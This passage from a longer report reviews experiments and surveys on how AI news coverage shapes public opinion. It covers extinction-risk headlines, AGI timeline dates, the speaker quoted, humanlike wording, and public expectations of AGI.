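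The same method would work for Tarbell. Its fellows arrive and leave on known dates, so researchers could compare a newsroom's AI stories before, during and after a fellowship with those of newsrooms that had no fellow. TBPN would be even easier to study, because its hosts had streamed for about 18 months before the sale. Researchers could count how often the hosts challenged guests from OpenAI and from its rivals before and after April 2026.

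## Experiments and surveys on what coverage does to readers

Critics of AI coverage usually assume that it changes what readers believe. Counting sources or reading articles closely can't show whether it does, so researchers run framing experiments, in which they randomly give people different versions of a text and compare their beliefs afterwards. The results so far suggest that an article about AI's dangers or benefits can shift opinions, at least for a few minutes. Changing the predicted date of advanced AI seems to have much less effect.

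### How a framing experiment works

An experiment can test whether the headline "AGI will arrive by 2028" makes people expect AGI sooner by randomly assigning participants to read either that headline or a neutral one. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike in age, politics, interest in technology and even traits nobody thought to measure. If their answers about when AGI will arrive then differ by more than chance would produce, the headline caused the difference. A survey of people who had already seen the headline makes its effect harder to isolate, because those people probably follow technology news and may have expected AGI soon anyway.

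*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered the same questions before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unchecked AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The event probably persuaded some of them, but the study had no randomly assigned comparison group, and people who choose to spend an evening on this subject are unlike most newspaper readers.

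Even with random assignment, an experiment differs from ordinary reading. Researchers pay participants to read something they might have scrolled past, show them no competing article, and question them minutes later. These conditions may exaggerate the effect of a single article. An experiment can also understate the effect of the news as a whole, because small effects may add up over months and the control group has been reading about AI for years too. If earlier coverage has already convinced people that AGI is near, one more article will change little.

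Experiments on what coverage does to readers are fairly rare. In Biały and colleagues' review of public attitudes, 12.4% of the studies used survey experiments and nearly 60% used ordinary surveys.

### Headlines about extinction

In October 2024 Fabrizio Gilardi, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and three colleagues argued in Nature Human Behaviour that researchers needed to learn how the main narratives about generative AI affect the public. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) lists four narratives from their article, including a warning that future systems could escape human control, an "effective accelerationist" case for building AI quickly because its benefits outweigh minimal risks, and a focus on present harms such as deepfakes. According to the Hertie School, Gilardi and colleagues think that these narratives may serve commercial or political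 interests and that the dominant ones can distort policy and research priorities.

Critics such as Lennard complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

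Each treatment group read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

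The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed these ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
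| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average, even if no effect were real.

If extinction headlines distracted people, they should lower ratings of immediate harms, but six of the seven effects are positive. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The published P value implies a 95% interval for Study 3 of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought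 the immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both, but much weaker evidence that newspapers and governments, which have limited space and time, can attend to both. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could rate one high without rating the other lower, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

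People who want to alarm the public have reached a similar view. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for an advocacy foundation, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Changing the date

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing how timeline claims affect readers. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" could replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing. The texts gave different years for this: 2026, 2030 or 2060.

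According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reading any of the study's three texts increased people's concern about unemployment but did not change their policy preferences. Texts with earlier predicted dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs than texts with later ones, or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

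UC Merced's press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible. Chance could also explain the result, because one group can easily reach statistical significance while another with nearly the same result falls short. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups was about 0.11 standard deviations.

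The press release is an example of careless reporting. Its claim that people "don't worry" doesn't follow from Menon and Zhang's study, which measured whether a forecast changed people's worries. The release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which seems to conflict with the abstract.

Their result should reassure critics who think that reporting "AGI by 2028" unchecked makes readers panic. But participants in 2024 may not have believed that AI could replace nurses by 2026, and the experiment might turn out differently now that AI can do much more. The study also tested ordinary adults, not the investors and university heads whose decisions a predicted date may influence most.

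### Changing the speaker

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short positive or negative one about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated that effect from −100 to 100. Compared with participants who read nothing, those who read positive texts rated it about 21 points higher, and those who read negative texts rated it about 29 points lower.

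The negative text lowered the rating by 30 points when it came from a journalist and by 28 when it came from a scientist, so the speaker hardly mattered. The negative texts also raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about five points on a similar scale, whereas the dates in Menon and Zhang's study did not change views on policy. So a short text can affect what people want governments to do, at least on a subject where few have firm opinions.

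Neither speaker stood to gain from the message, so the experiment can't show whether readers discount a chief executive's forecast. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) provides raw data from an experiment that did include speakers with a stake in the message. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read a mock social media post about a risk from AI, rather than a predicted date, attributed to one of six sources, among them AI companies, scientists and traditional media. Each source had only about 106 readers, enough to detect large differences in trust but not small ones.

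No known experiment has shown readers the same AGI prediction with and without an independent expert, or attributed it to a chief executive in one version and an outside researcher in another. The advice to quote independent sources therefore rests on what readers need to know, and nobody has shown that quoting them changes what readers believe. One experiment could vary the date, the speaker and the presence of an expert together. With 3,200 participants, 1,600 would see each version of each feature, so the difference between two versions would have a margin of error of about 0.07 standard deviations. Researchers should also question the participants again a month later to see whether any effect lasts.

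### Changing the words

Many close readings of AI coverage assume that small choices of wording influence readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this assumption for language that makes AI sound human. They prepared two versions of the same articles. In one, nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants read seven or eight pages and had to pass a comprehension test.

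Hou and colleagues found that humanlike wording made little or no difference to 12 of the 13 opinions they measured, including whether humans might lose control of AI. The result for the other opinion was inconclusive. Of the 815 people in the sample, 97 instead read a "doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks. They came away with a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but did not become more likely to think that AI would replace human workers.

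The drop in confidence in safety testing is less certain than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, and compared the doomsday readers' later answers only with their own earlier ones. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because they asked the same question both times.

An article's content therefore seems to matter more than whether it describes AI as thinking. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) fits this conclusion. Short videos that presented language models as companions changed which mental abilities viewers thought the models had, and a follow-up with 604 people produced the same result. But these videos gave viewers a different account of what the models are for, which is a bigger change than replacing a few verbs.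 Hou and colleagues point out that slight effects of wording could still build up with repeated exposure. They also didn't test the wording that matters most for timeline claims, such as "AGI will arrive" against "AI chief predicts AGI".

### What people already expect

Readers bring their own ideas about AI to an article. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examines how people form these ideas. The study combines software analysis of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts with interviews of 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The professionals struggled to keep up with new information, talk about AI with colleagues and family, decide who was responsible for its effects, and choose between competing goals.

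Anthis and colleagues found that people use frames to cope with these difficulties, and that the frames compete in three debates: whether experts design AI from the top down or it emerges from huge amounts of computing, whether it is a tool or a kind of mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. A reader who regards AI as an ordinary tool will probably dismiss "AGI by 2028" however well the reporter explains it. But all the interviewees worked in AI, so they may have learned their frames from colleagues rather than newspapers.

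Surveys show that many Americans expected AGI very soon even before the forecasts of 2025 and 2026. In the 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median guess was two years until AGI and five until superintelligence. Those figures exclude people who answered "never", so they overstate the public's confidence. Only 23% of respondents trusted AI companies to put safety before profit, so people can evidently believe that the companies are close to AGI without trusting them.

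A more recent survey by Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about AI's economic effects. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI's abilities by 2030. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the public sample had 401 people, who chose between three scenarios of AI progress instead of naming a year for AGI.

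In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. Quoting an independent scientist may therefore reassure some readers more than others. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". The institute has a stake in such results, and the wording of its question makes it easy to agree.

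### When coverage and opinion match

Graves-Sandriman (2026) writes in *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* that the media's framing of a technology is often "mirrored" in audiences' opinions. This similarity does not by itself show that the coverage produced the opinions. For example, North American newspapers draw more cautionary lessons about AI than outlets in several other regions, but if a survey found North Americans more worried, the newspapers would not necessarily be the cause.

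Public worry could also shape coverage, because editors choose stories they think will interest their readers. Or something else, such as a wave of layoffs, could give reporters gloomy stories to write and worry the public even if nobody read them. Comparing countries can't separate these explanations, but comparing people within each country would help. If people who never follow the news are just as worried as those who read it every day, news coverage is probably not the main cause of their worry.

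In a pilot study for GovAI's 2019 report *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans gave a median probability of 44% that such AI would exist by 2027, and their forecasts were more optimistic than those of AI experts. ChatGPT came out more than three years later, so recent coverage of Altman or Amodei can't have created the belief that highly capable AI was close, though it may have strengthened it.

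Surveys that follow the same people over time provide even better evidence. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found that Americans' use of technology news predicted later changes in their support for AI. It also predicted whether they described AI as social progress and whether they described it as a Pandora's box, so the news may have given them arguments for both sides. The result doesn't prove that the news changed their minds, because someone who is already becoming interested in AI may start reading about it. To settle the question, researchers would have to pay randomly chosen people to follow different news sources for several months and survey them throughout.
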